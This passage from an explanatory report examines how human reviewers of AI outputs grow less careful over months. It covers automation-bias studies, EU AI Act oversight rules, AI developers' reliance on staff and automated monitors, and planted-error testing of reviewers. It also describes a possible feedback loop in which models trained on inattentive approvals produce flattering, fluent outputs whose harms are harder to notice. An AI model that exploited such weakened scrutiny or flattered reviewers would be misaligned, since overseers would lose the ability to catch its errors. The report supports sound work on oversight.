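| Thought they could solve difficult problems unaided | 90.0% | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Thought they could check answers to difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |

By the third wave, people used AI more and considered it more reliable than at the start, but fewer thought they could check its answers to difficult problems. Hümmer and colleagues describe this as a new bottleneck, in which answers are easy to get but hard to confirm.

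The samples are too small to support strong conclusions. People joined and left between waves, and the share with a postgraduate education fell from 62% to 52%, so people in the third wave may have been less confident in their mathematics. The final 68.1% is about 15 of 22 people, and four more yes answers would have returned the figure to its original level.

Even a real drop in confidence could mean either that people lost skill by leaving difficult problems to the AI, or that their judgment improved as they learned how hard its answers are to check. Hümmer and colleagues asked people whether they could check an answer, but did not test how well they did so.

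Participants showed signs of overconfidence. On the hardest problem in the third wave, 93.8% of those asked believed the solution was correct, but only 47.8% of submitted answers were. However, the researchers asked only people who had used ChatGPT for the problem, so the two percentages may describe different groups.

### Years with an AI planner

Fewer studies cover professionals who have used one system for years. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. The experts had come to trust the system even though they could clearly describe its flaws.

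Their trust suffered setbacks as it grew, because the company kept trying to improve the system and the changes made it harder to understand and control. These setbacks were reasonable, since one version's track record is weaker evidence about the next version.

The experts also overrode decisions they knew were correct, in order to protect their colleagues' well-being. For example, a planner might reject an efficient schedule that would exhaust a driver. In a log of decisions, such an override would look like distrust of the AI or a caught error, though it is neither.

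Interviews can show how people remember their trust developing, but not how often they checked the plans in their first month or their fiftieth. Experts who never came to trust the system may also have changed jobs before anyone interviewed them.

### Studies that come closer to checking

Few studies have recorded how people check AI outputs over weeks or months. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) coded what people said in conversations with an AI over one month. Agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%. Questioning of the AI rose from 12.8% to 17.7% by the second week, then fell to 15.6%. Questioning therefore ended the month higher than it began, although the paper describes it as declining. People can evidently come to agree with an AI more and question it more at the same time. Asking the AI a question is a weak form of checking, since the same system supplies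 the answer.

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 professional software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. They asked whether using an AI assistant meant spending more or less time on various tasks. For reviewing code, 40% gave a higher rating the second time and 23% gave a lower one, a difference that could be due to chance. But the overall balance shifted significantly from designing and writing code toward reviewing, testing and debugging it.

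These engineers said they continued to check the code. But they may have spent more time on it because there was more code to check, in which case each line could still have received less attention.

The long-term evidence on trust is somewhat more consistent. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition rated a chatbot as increasingly competent and useful over repeated sessions. Whether such a rise is justified depends partly on which of the system's mistakes people notice.

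### Errors people see and errors they miss

A simple formula describes how someone might learn a system's accuracy from experience. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use it as a benchmark for how people's beliefs about an AI change:

estimated accuracy = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the person's starting estimate, S is the number of past outputs that estimate counts for, c is the number of successes since then and f is the number of failures. Suppose a clerk starts out believing that 70% of AI-drafted letters are sound, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from reading ten letters. The clerk then reads ten letters, and the fifth and tenth are faulty.

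| | Estimate if the clerk notices both faults | Estimate if the clerk notices neither |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first letter | 70% | 70% |
| After four sound letters | 79% | 79% |
| After the fifth, which is faulty | 73% | 80% |
| After four more sound letters | 79% | 84% |
| After the tenth, which is faulty | 75% | 85% |

A clerk who misses a fault in an AI assistant's letter counts that letter as a success. If the assistant's true accuracy is 80%, then after thousands of letters, a clerk who noticed every fault would estimate 80%, and a clerk who noticed none would estimate 100%.

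A worse system can seem better if its errors are harder to notice. Suppose the old software got 10% of letters wrong, always in obvious ways, so the clerk came to estimate its accuracy at 90%. Its replacement gets 20% wrong, but writes so fluently that the clerk notices only a quarter of the errors. The clerk now sees a problem in 5% of letters and raises the estimate to 95%, despite checking no less carefully than before.

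People do not follow the formula closely. Biswas and colleagues analyzed 7,200 trials in which 240 participants saw an AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct and reported how accurate they expected the AI to be in future. In 67.3% of trials, the reported expectation did not change, though some participants may have made small adjustments without reporting them. Participants were more likely to revise their reported expectation when the outcome clashed with it, so one visible error should affect a trusting user more than another success.

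Participants in that experiment, like the doctors in the diagnosis study, learned the correct answer after every decision. Most people who use an AI assistant at work don't. In the table, the effect of unnoticed errors is calculated rather than observed.

*Looks Fine to Me* reports an experiment in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed two rounds of three short programming tasks with an AI agent. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, failed a test for another, and for the remaining task contained a defect that the tests did not reveal and nobody pointed out at the time. The instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

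Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the required tests, such as by trying an example or asking the agent to review its own work, but these extra checks often could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds, and rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal that.

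A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a failed test, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. In the clerk's table, four sound letters make up for one noticed fault. For these participants, a single success may have ended the extra alertness, even if their opinion of the agent recovered more slowly.

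However, only six people contributed to the group of 11, and some defects were much harder to find than others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the tasks, but overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. The catch rate rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, while participants made additional checks about as often as before (in 91% to 92% of tasks). Their checks were better targeted, probably because they now knew that code could pass the tests and still be wrong, though practice may also have helped. Researchers who only counted checks would have missed this improvement and could miss a decline in the same way.

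### What people say about checking less

Before the experiment, the same team interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, including students and working professionals, and asked them to recall times when they had accepted an output without evaluating it carefully. The interviews can therefore help explain why people check less, but they don't measure how often this happens.

Interviewees said that how closely they checked the AI's work depended on the stakes, how much time they had, whether the task interested them and how confident they were in the AI. One would not use AI output directly for high-priority work but readily accepted it for minor tasks. When rushed, another cared mainly about finishing, even if the quality suffered. A third had examined the AI's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless".

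Some interviewees deliberately chose to check AI outputs less, and one called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others noticed only afterward that they had been checking less. One said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) found similar explanations in a much larger American survey, conducted in May 2025 and reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. They surveyed 1,503 people and received 890 usable answers to an open question about checking. Three-quarters of those who answered said they checked at least sometimes. Common reasons for not checking were that the task was unimportant, that the person trusted the AI or that checking defeated the purpose of saving time.

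Some survey respondents had checked the AI's outputs at first but stopped after long use. Others had learned to check because they kept finding mistakes, such as references that did not exist. Whether people came to check more or less apparently depended on the errors they had seen. Since the survey asked each person only once, it cannot show which change was more common.

### Is checking less a sensible use of effort?

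People have limited time to verify AI outputs, and they seem to focus on those where mistakes matter more. When Pyae asked which outputs people always verify, 68% chose factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. A wrong date in a report is usually more harmful than a weak suggestion for a birthday party.

People also have some sense of how thoroughly they have checked. In the programming experiment, 16 participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point out of five more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort. If others felt the same, the misses partly reflect a reasonable decision to limit effort on a laboratory exercise, and the same people might catch more in their own work.

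The main objection is that a sensible decision about effort needs a good estimate of the error rate, and unnoticed errors make that estimate too low. With the clerk's figures from the earlier example, careful reading is worthwhile when 20% of letters are faulty but not when 5% are. If 20% are faulty and the clerk notices only a quarter of the faults, he or she will estimate the rate at 5% and wrongly conclude that careful reading isn't worthwhile.

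Checking only what looks wrong has a similar weakness. In the American survey, 11% of those who answered said they checked results that seemed suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that such users may not check an output when its only errors are hard for them to spot.

Sensible choice also does not easily explain the lapses that interviewees noticed only afterward, because they had not weighed anything at the time. Even a well-judged check is limited by the reviewer's skill. One interviewee felt that their coding had become rusty from generating everything with AI. In the experiment, beginners caught 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did, and the less experienced programmers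 were not correspondingly less confident.

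## Laws and company policies that rely on steady human review

Some laws and company policies use human review of AI outputs to protect people other than the reviewer, such as job applicants, patients or the public. Examples include the European Union's AI Act and AI developers' review of their own models' work. Both depend on reviewers staying careful for years, and neither clearly requires anyone to check that they do.

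### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act sets detailed requirements for *high-risk* systems. These include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, and safety components in products such as machinery. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between *providers*, which develop these systems, and *deployers*, which use them. The European Commission's text of Article 14, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires providers to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively. For example, the design must enable an employee who reviews an AI's ranking of job applicants to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The provider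 must also enable the employee "to remain aware" of automation bias.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* separately requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. Many were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

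Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires providers to make reviewers aware of the bias but not to reduce it, and a provider might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual. Warnings have worked poorly in both Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment and vigilance research. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice alone should not be enough, because the article requires oversight to be effective.

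Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer handles. Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not mention automation bias, though they think it plausible that deployers must address the causes they control. They also see a risk that a provider anxious to comply could design a system that encourages reviewers to reject sound outputs, harming the deployer and the people the decisions affect.

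For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to names, the Act bars the deployer from acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer catches 80% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 4% of false matches get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If each reviewer's rate falls to 50%, 25% get past both. The true figures would probably be higher, because a close lookalike can fool both reviewers.

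### Whether anyone must measure the catch rate

Articles 14 and 26 do not explicitly require anyone to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. The Act comes closest in its rules on monitoring systems after they go on the market. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 72*, providers must collect data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and use it to evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements for high-risk AI. Article 14 is one of those requirements, so a regulator could argue that a provider needs to know whether reviewers still catch errors. But Article 72 does not mention reviewers, and much of the information would have to come from deployers.

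The Commission could settle the question in its guidance on monitoring plans, due by 2 September 2027. The guidance will include a template, but the amendment dropped an earlier requirement for a binding one, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Technical standards could also fill the gap. In August 2026, the German standards body DIN published a draft European standard on human oversight as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft has clauses on testing for automation bias, on overload, and on reviewing who carries out oversight. However, a single test before release would not reveal a later decline in scrutiny.

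The minimum period for keeping logs is also short, at six months unless a system's purpose or another law calls for longer. A deployer that deletes its logs after six months can't compare a reviewer's first month with their twelfth.

Automation bias would be hard to prove in court, even with good records. One bad decision is rarely enough, because a careful reviewer can also make a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look at time stamps for signs of inattention. But speed is weak evidence of inattention, as the study of English mammogram readers showed.

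Sometimes it is unclear whether the AI made an error. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider considers a result unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. The human reviewer may still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind the reviewer to the provider's threshold. An auditor could therefore count the reviewer's approval as a missed error or as a sound decision.

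### Meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company cannot avoid the rule by having someone sign off on whatever the software decides. Van Kolfschooten (2024) explains in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* that the European Data Protection Board interprets the rule as requiring meaningful human involvement by someone competent to change the decision.

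This test depends more on what the reviewer does, whereas Article 14 mainly concerns what the system's design allows. A decline in review could therefore change the legal position. If a loan officer studied each application in January but by June was approving the software's decisions without reading them, the June decisions would arguably be solely automated, even if the bank's written procedure had not changed.

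No particular rate of catching errors separates meaningful human involvement from token involvement. Van Kolfschooten discusses doctors who use AI to diagnose skin cancer. The doctor formally makes the diagnosis but may trust the AI's judgment more than their own. Van Kolfschooten concludes that courts will probably have to decide such cases one by one.

In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a company that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court treated the score itself as a decision, although the bank made the final choice, and noted that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. How often people follow a system can therefore matter in law, even though it doesn't show how carefully they checked the system's output.

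When Article 22 allows a solely automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the result. If a court accepts a careless reviewer's involvement as meaningful, the decision no longer counts as solely automated, and the person affected may lose these protections while gaining little from the review.

### Can oversight rules legitimize flawed systems?

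Ben Green argues more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can legitimize flawed systems. If people cannot do the checking a rule assigns them, the flaws remain, but the presence of a reviewer makes the system look safe enough to adopt.

How much harm a rule that relies on steady human review does depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose an agency's system makes 50 harmful errors a month and its reviewer catches 30% of them. If the agency would have used the system anyway, the reviewer cuts the harmful errors that reach people from 50 to 35. If the agency adopted the system only because a person would check it, the rule led to 35 harmful errors a month that would not otherwise have occurred.

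Article 14 of the AI Act directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a reviewer cannot substitute for a sound system. If Laux and Ruschemeier are right that oversight must be effective, a reviewer who is there only for show does not satisfy the law. Some reviewers also do the job well for months, as the airport screeners who received feedback did.

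These replies are convincing only where someone checks how well the reviewers perform. *The oversight paradox*, an essay on the World Economic Forum's website, proposes that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer. This would meet much of Green's criticism if reviewers had to demonstrate the ability regularly. The essay gives the example of a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them and may no longer notice a strategic omission.

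### How AI developers rely on their staff

AI developers depend on human review when they use their current models to build the next ones. Nolan (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. Google has said that its engineers approve AI-generated code, according to a source that Bodkin and colleagues cite.

AI also does a growing share of the research. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all this without understanding the work. Google's engineers can also approve work without understanding it, and neither company's statement shows how many faults its reviewers catch.

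Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company is delegating more and more of AI development to AI systems. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened. Anthropic also runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*.

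When human review delays work, reviewers are at least not approving everything unread, but the delay also gives the company a reason to review less. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. If reviewers at a company faced the same growth and had no extra time, they could spend only about 35% as long on each line.

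Some staff say they have passed that point. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon wrote that there was "really no choice" but to have another AI read the model's output. In roon's view, people had still been reading the code a model generation or so earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These accounts show that some researchers have lost track of the work, but they don't show how common this is or how many faults get through.

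Missed flaws in training code could be especially serious. If one affects the finished model, the company may have to train the model again, or may never notice the flaw. Rules that take effect only when a company releases a model come too late to prevent this.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how often people intervene in their agents' work. Bodkin and colleagues consider these the closest available measure of understanding, but someone may intervene simply because the agent has visibly failed. Neither company has proposed a level at which its figures would trigger limits on development.

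### Six months of declining review

Suppose a company makes a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, that its AI is safe to use because people review the outputs. The company assumes that the AI produces 50 harmful outputs a month and that reviewers catch 80% of them. Ten would then get through each month, or 60 in six months.

The table compares this assumption with two cases in which the catch rate falls by ten percentage points a month. In one, the AI keeps producing 50 harmful outputs a month, and in the other it improves.

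| Month | Missed if the catch rate stays at 80% | Declining catch rate | Missed if harmful outputs stay at 50 | Harmful outputs if the AI improves | Missed if the AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 70% | 15 | 40 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 60% | 20 | 30 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 50% | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 40% | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 10 | 30% | 35 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Total | 60 | | 135 | 155 | about 54 |

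If the reviewers' catch rate falls and the AI doesn't improve, 135 harmful outputs get through, more than twice as many as the company assumed. If the AI improves as well, only about 54 do. A declining catch rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean more harm, but the AI has to improve a lot to make up for it. If reviewers catch 30% of harmful outputs, the AI can produce only about 14 a month to keep the number that get through to ten or fewer.

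As with the insurance clerk, the number of outputs that reviewers stop would not tell the company which case it was in.

Even in the favorable case, the company has lost much of its protection against a bad update. If a new version of the AI produces 50 harmful outputs in the seventh month, reviewers who catch 30% of them will miss 35, compared with the ten they would have missed in the first month.

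A safety case therefore needs regular measurements of the catch rate and the number of harmful outputs. With only five harmful outputs a month, the company would probably have to plant errors to estimate the catch rate. It would also need to consider severity, since one leak of medical records can do more harm than dozens of misleading letters.

### Does the design of AI agents erode oversight?

The example treats the AI's errors and the reviewers' attention as separate, but each may affect the other. Mitchell and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that the design of current AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The user has to complete a task and supervise the agent at the same time, while the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People also lose practice at the work they are supposed to judge.

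Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often train AI models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. A tired reviewer may approve an output because it sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers count that approval as success, the next model may produce more such outputs, which reviewers tend to scrutinize even less. Harmful outputs could then seem to become rarer only because they are harder to notice.

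The paper presents this as a potential feedback loop. It cites evidence for some of the steps, such as research in which users preferred AI models that flattered them, but does not show the whole loop operating in a deployed system.

Systems of many agents may strain human reviewers further. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures.

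Mitchell and colleagues do not expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize, and that agents' abilities are changing too quickly for people to adjust. They also argue that better tools help but cannot prevent fatigue or make up for a reviewer's lack of skill. However, the experiment with more informative approval prompts showed that design can make a large difference.

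A more fundamental objection is that human review will matter less as AI systems become safer. If agents produce few enough harmful outputs, total harm can fall even as reviewers get worse, as in the last column of the table. Automated reviewers may also do better than people, as Anthropic's classifier did in the company's experiment with permission prompts. On this view, companies might prevent more harm by spending money on the AI or on automated checks instead of on keeping reviewers alert.

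Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances that would make oversight unnecessary, and that laws and safety frameworks still require it. They also doubt that training on people's preferences will produce such advances, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less skeptical.

The objection is right that a high human catch rate is only a means of preventing harm. But a company that makes this argument has to show that harmful outputs are becoming rarer, and it cannot use approvals from the same inattentive reviewers as evidence. It could test the AI and its automated reviewers on known errors, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Such tests can justify less human review for the kinds of harm they cover, but not for kinds of failure that nobody thought to test.

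## Ways to keep review effective, and the evidence for them

Companies can test their reviewers on known errors just as they test their AI. Airports have long done this with baggage screeners, and the idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often made similar suggestions for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

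### Planted errors at airports

The airport version is called threat image projection. As a screener inspects X-rays of passengers' bags, software adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to 1–4% of the X-rays. When the screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it planted one. If it did, the screener must examine the bag again without the planted image. If it didn't, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.

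Planted images may also keep screeners attentive, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. The images give screeners regular feedback, which Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, link to motivation and better performance. EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to the job.

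The best test of the method as a measurement is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). The researchers analyzed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the screeners' scores with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners with higher scores did better in the covert tests, with the odds of finding the smuggled item rising by about 46% for each standard deviation in score. But screeners overall found only 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images, so a screener who scores 90% won't necessarily catch 90% of real weapons.

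The average score rose rather than fell over the four years. Better training or staff selection could explain the rise, but so could familiarity with the images. The average screener saw about 345 planted images every six months, from two libraries of about 1,000 images that showed each object from four angles. At that rate, a screener would see the same object several times in four years.

The study had no comparison group that worked without planted images, so it supports using them to measure attention more than to sustain it. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* reports that changing how often threats appeared in a simulated screening task shifted screeners' criterion, meaning how much evidence they needed before reporting a threat. Planted errors may therefore make reviewers more willing to object without making them better at recognizing faults. That would still help a reviewer who had become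 too reluctant to object, but it would also increase false alarms. The airport's data covered only hits and misses, so they could not show whether false alarms increased.

### Planting errors among AI outputs

To test the insurance clerk, an employer would first need realistic faults. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 airport screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% contained either a visual flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learned to look for these oddities could score well and still miss real weapons.

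Faults in text are also hard to imitate. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system found 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. It is unknown how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. The clerk's employer could reuse mistakes from past letters, including missing clauses, but these would not include the kinds of mistake that nobody had noticed.

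The employer also needs a safe way to remove the planted errors. A planted gun exists only on the airport screener's monitor, but an approved letter goes to a customer. The software would have to hold back every letter with a planted error, whatever the clerk decided, and then show the clerk the real letter, as airports show the screener the real image of the bag. With code, it would also have to stop other programmers or agents from building on the planted change.

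Finally, the clerk must not be able to exploit the test. If 3% of letters contain planted errors and 0.1% contain real ones, about 30 of every 31 errors are planted, and a clerk who learned to recognize those could get a perfect score without catching any real ones. Buser and colleagues warn that instant feedback may lead screeners to assume a bag is safe once the software reports that it planted nothing. The clerk could likewise hold back a doubtful letter just to find out whether it was a test, and send it if it wasn't. Delaying the feedback would prevent this, though the clerk might learn less from it. The employer would also have to count how many sound letters the clerk held back.

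Measuring one reviewer's performance also takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that a rough ranking of screeners took about 100 planted images each, and that a ranking reliable enough to have consequences for individuals took about 214 on average. If errors are planted rarely, reaching those numbers could take months.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI developers plant flaws throughout their agents' work and report the share that gets past both automated monitors and people. They note that US regulators already require clinical laboratories to process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not. Apollo Research, where most of the team works, has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors with planted failures. According to the paper, nobody has run or published a comparable test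 of the people who review what those monitors flag.

Such a test would be slow at Anthropic, where people read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that monitors flag each week. If one in every 50 transcripts they read had a planted flaw, reviewers would take almost two years to see 100 planted flaws. Pistillo and colleagues also expect the results to overstate how well reviewers do in practice, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

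### Forming a view before seeing another

Reviewers may follow someone else's conclusion less if they reach their own first. In English breast screening, the software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared readings with that opinion hidden and visible for 1.1 million women at 43 centers.

When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for tests, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if the first reader's decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. A disagreement sends the case to a third reader or a group, whereas if both readers agree on a false alarm, the woman usually goes straight for tests. With hidden decisions, the program recalled slightly fewer women (3.96% against 4.16%), and a larger share of those recalled had cancer (22.1% against 20.6%). The cancer detection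 rate was about the same.

The centers were not assigned at random and may have differed in other ways. First readers also recalled fewer women at centers that hid their decisions from the second reader, although hiding could not have influenced the first readers. That difference was more than half as large as the difference between second readers. But six centers that used both arrangements also recalled fewer women when decisions were hidden.

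Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which hiding the first reader's decision from the second raised the share of cancers caught from 76% to 83%, but also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. The Dutch program had no further reader to settle disagreements, which may explain why the readers' independence mattered more there.

The equivalent in AI review is for reviewers to record their own answer before seeing the system's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, but it gives up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, because the clerk would have to work out each settlement before opening the draft. An employer could require it for a random sample of letters, which would also show how often the clerk and the AI disagree when they work independently.

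Independent reading may not help reviewers catch faults that the AI fails to mention. In the English data, when the first reader had found nothing suspicious, hiding that decision made almost no difference to how often the second reader recalled the woman. Neither mammography study tested whether independent reading prevents a decline over months.

### Expecting to be checked

People may also check more carefully if they expect to answer for their decisions. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable made more effort to verify their decisions and showed less automation bias. Announcing an accountability policy may not have the same effect, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more.

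Reviewers do not necessarily stay careful just because they know they are being watched. Anthropic's paid testers knew they were in an evaluation, yet they approved most of the dangerous commands. Uber's operators had a camera pointed at them, but managers rarely looked at the footage. Airport screeners, by contrast, know that their employer scores how many planted weapons they find. This accountability may contribute to their good results, as may feedback and more frequent targets, but the airport studies cannot separate these effects.

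How carefully people review also depends on what they are accountable for. A clerk who must answer only for faulty letters has a reason to hold back every doubtful one, but a daily quota would give the clerk a reason to send them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny, and keeping review separate from jobs in which people benefit when the output is approved.

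### Doing part of the work by hand

Regular work without AI is meant to prevent deskilling. People may learn less when they use AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. These developers were acquiring a skill, so the experiments do not show how much unaided practice an expert needs to keep one.

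The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that occasional manual work may not be enough to maintain skill. If AI caused the decline in the doctors' unaided detection rate, working without AI on some days did not prevent it. Manual work would still be useful for measuring skill. For example, if the clerk settled ten claims a month without AI, the employer could see whether the clerk's unaided accuracy was falling.

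A system can let people share a task with it instead of alternating between manual and automated work. Some partly automated cars keep their steering support on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while others switch it off. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (IIHS, 2024) reports a survey in which 1,260 regular users who owned Ford, Nissan, General Motors or Tesla cars were shown videos of highway driving. In one video, the car passed a pickup whose trailer had been weaving in and out of its lane.

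In that situation, owners of Ford and Nissan cars, which allow shared steering, were 48% less likely than owners of the other makes to say they would drive on without touching the wheel, and 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side. Most owners believed that their car allowed shared steering whether or not it did, so conscious knowledge of the design probably doesn't explain the difference. IIHS suggests that drivers avoid intervening when they have to switch the system back on every time, as they do in cars without shared steering.

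The survey recorded what people said they would do, and drivers who choose a Ford may differ from those who choose a Tesla. Observed driving is less encouraging, because the Volvo groups whose updated cars allowed more steering spent more time on side activities than the first group, though the groups also differed in other ways. Shared control at least gives drivers something useful to do, whereas drivers learned to satisfy attention reminders by nudging the wheel.

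Similarly, letting the clerk correct a single sentence in a draft directly makes small faults easy to fix. If every correction made the software rewrite the whole letter, the clerk would be tempted to leave small faults alone.

### Automated first review

An automated filter can approve routine actions and send only the rest to a person. People then review fewer requests, and a larger share of them should be refused.

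We can estimate the benefit of filtering prompts using the catch rates from Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times in a long session, and 10 of the actions, spread evenly, are harmful. The user catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. The first 50 prompts contain half a harmful action on average, so the user catches 0.5 × 17% + 9.5 × 5%, or about 0.6 harmful actions. If a filter instead passes on only 40 prompts, which contain 8 of the harmful actions, and the user catches 17% of those, the user catches about 1.4.

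| | Prompts the user sees | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 10 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| Filter | 40 | 8 | 1.4 | 8.6 |

With the filter, the user sees 4% as many prompts and catches more than twice as many harmful actions. But the user approves 6.6 of the 8 harmful actions that the filter passes on, and never sees the other two. Human review now depends on the filter, and if the filter passed on fewer than about 3.3 of the 10 harmful actions, the user would catch fewer than without it.

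The 17% may be too low for this situation, because one prompt in five is harmful and people tend to catch more faults when faults are common. Yan tested a similar arrangement, in which a model screened a simulated assistant's 18 actions and referred 10 to participants, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. The 44 participants who saw only those 10 prompts blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, compared with 59.6% for participants who were asked about all 18. Seeing fewer prompts saved time but did not make participants better at blocking unwanted actions. However, 18 prompts are too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who face hundreds.

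A filter can stop more harmful actions by blocking them itself. In the example, blocking all 40 actions would stop eight harmful ones instead of 1.4, but would also stop 32 harmless ones. Anthropic's auto mode blocks actions this way, and the agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval if the agent cannot make progress.

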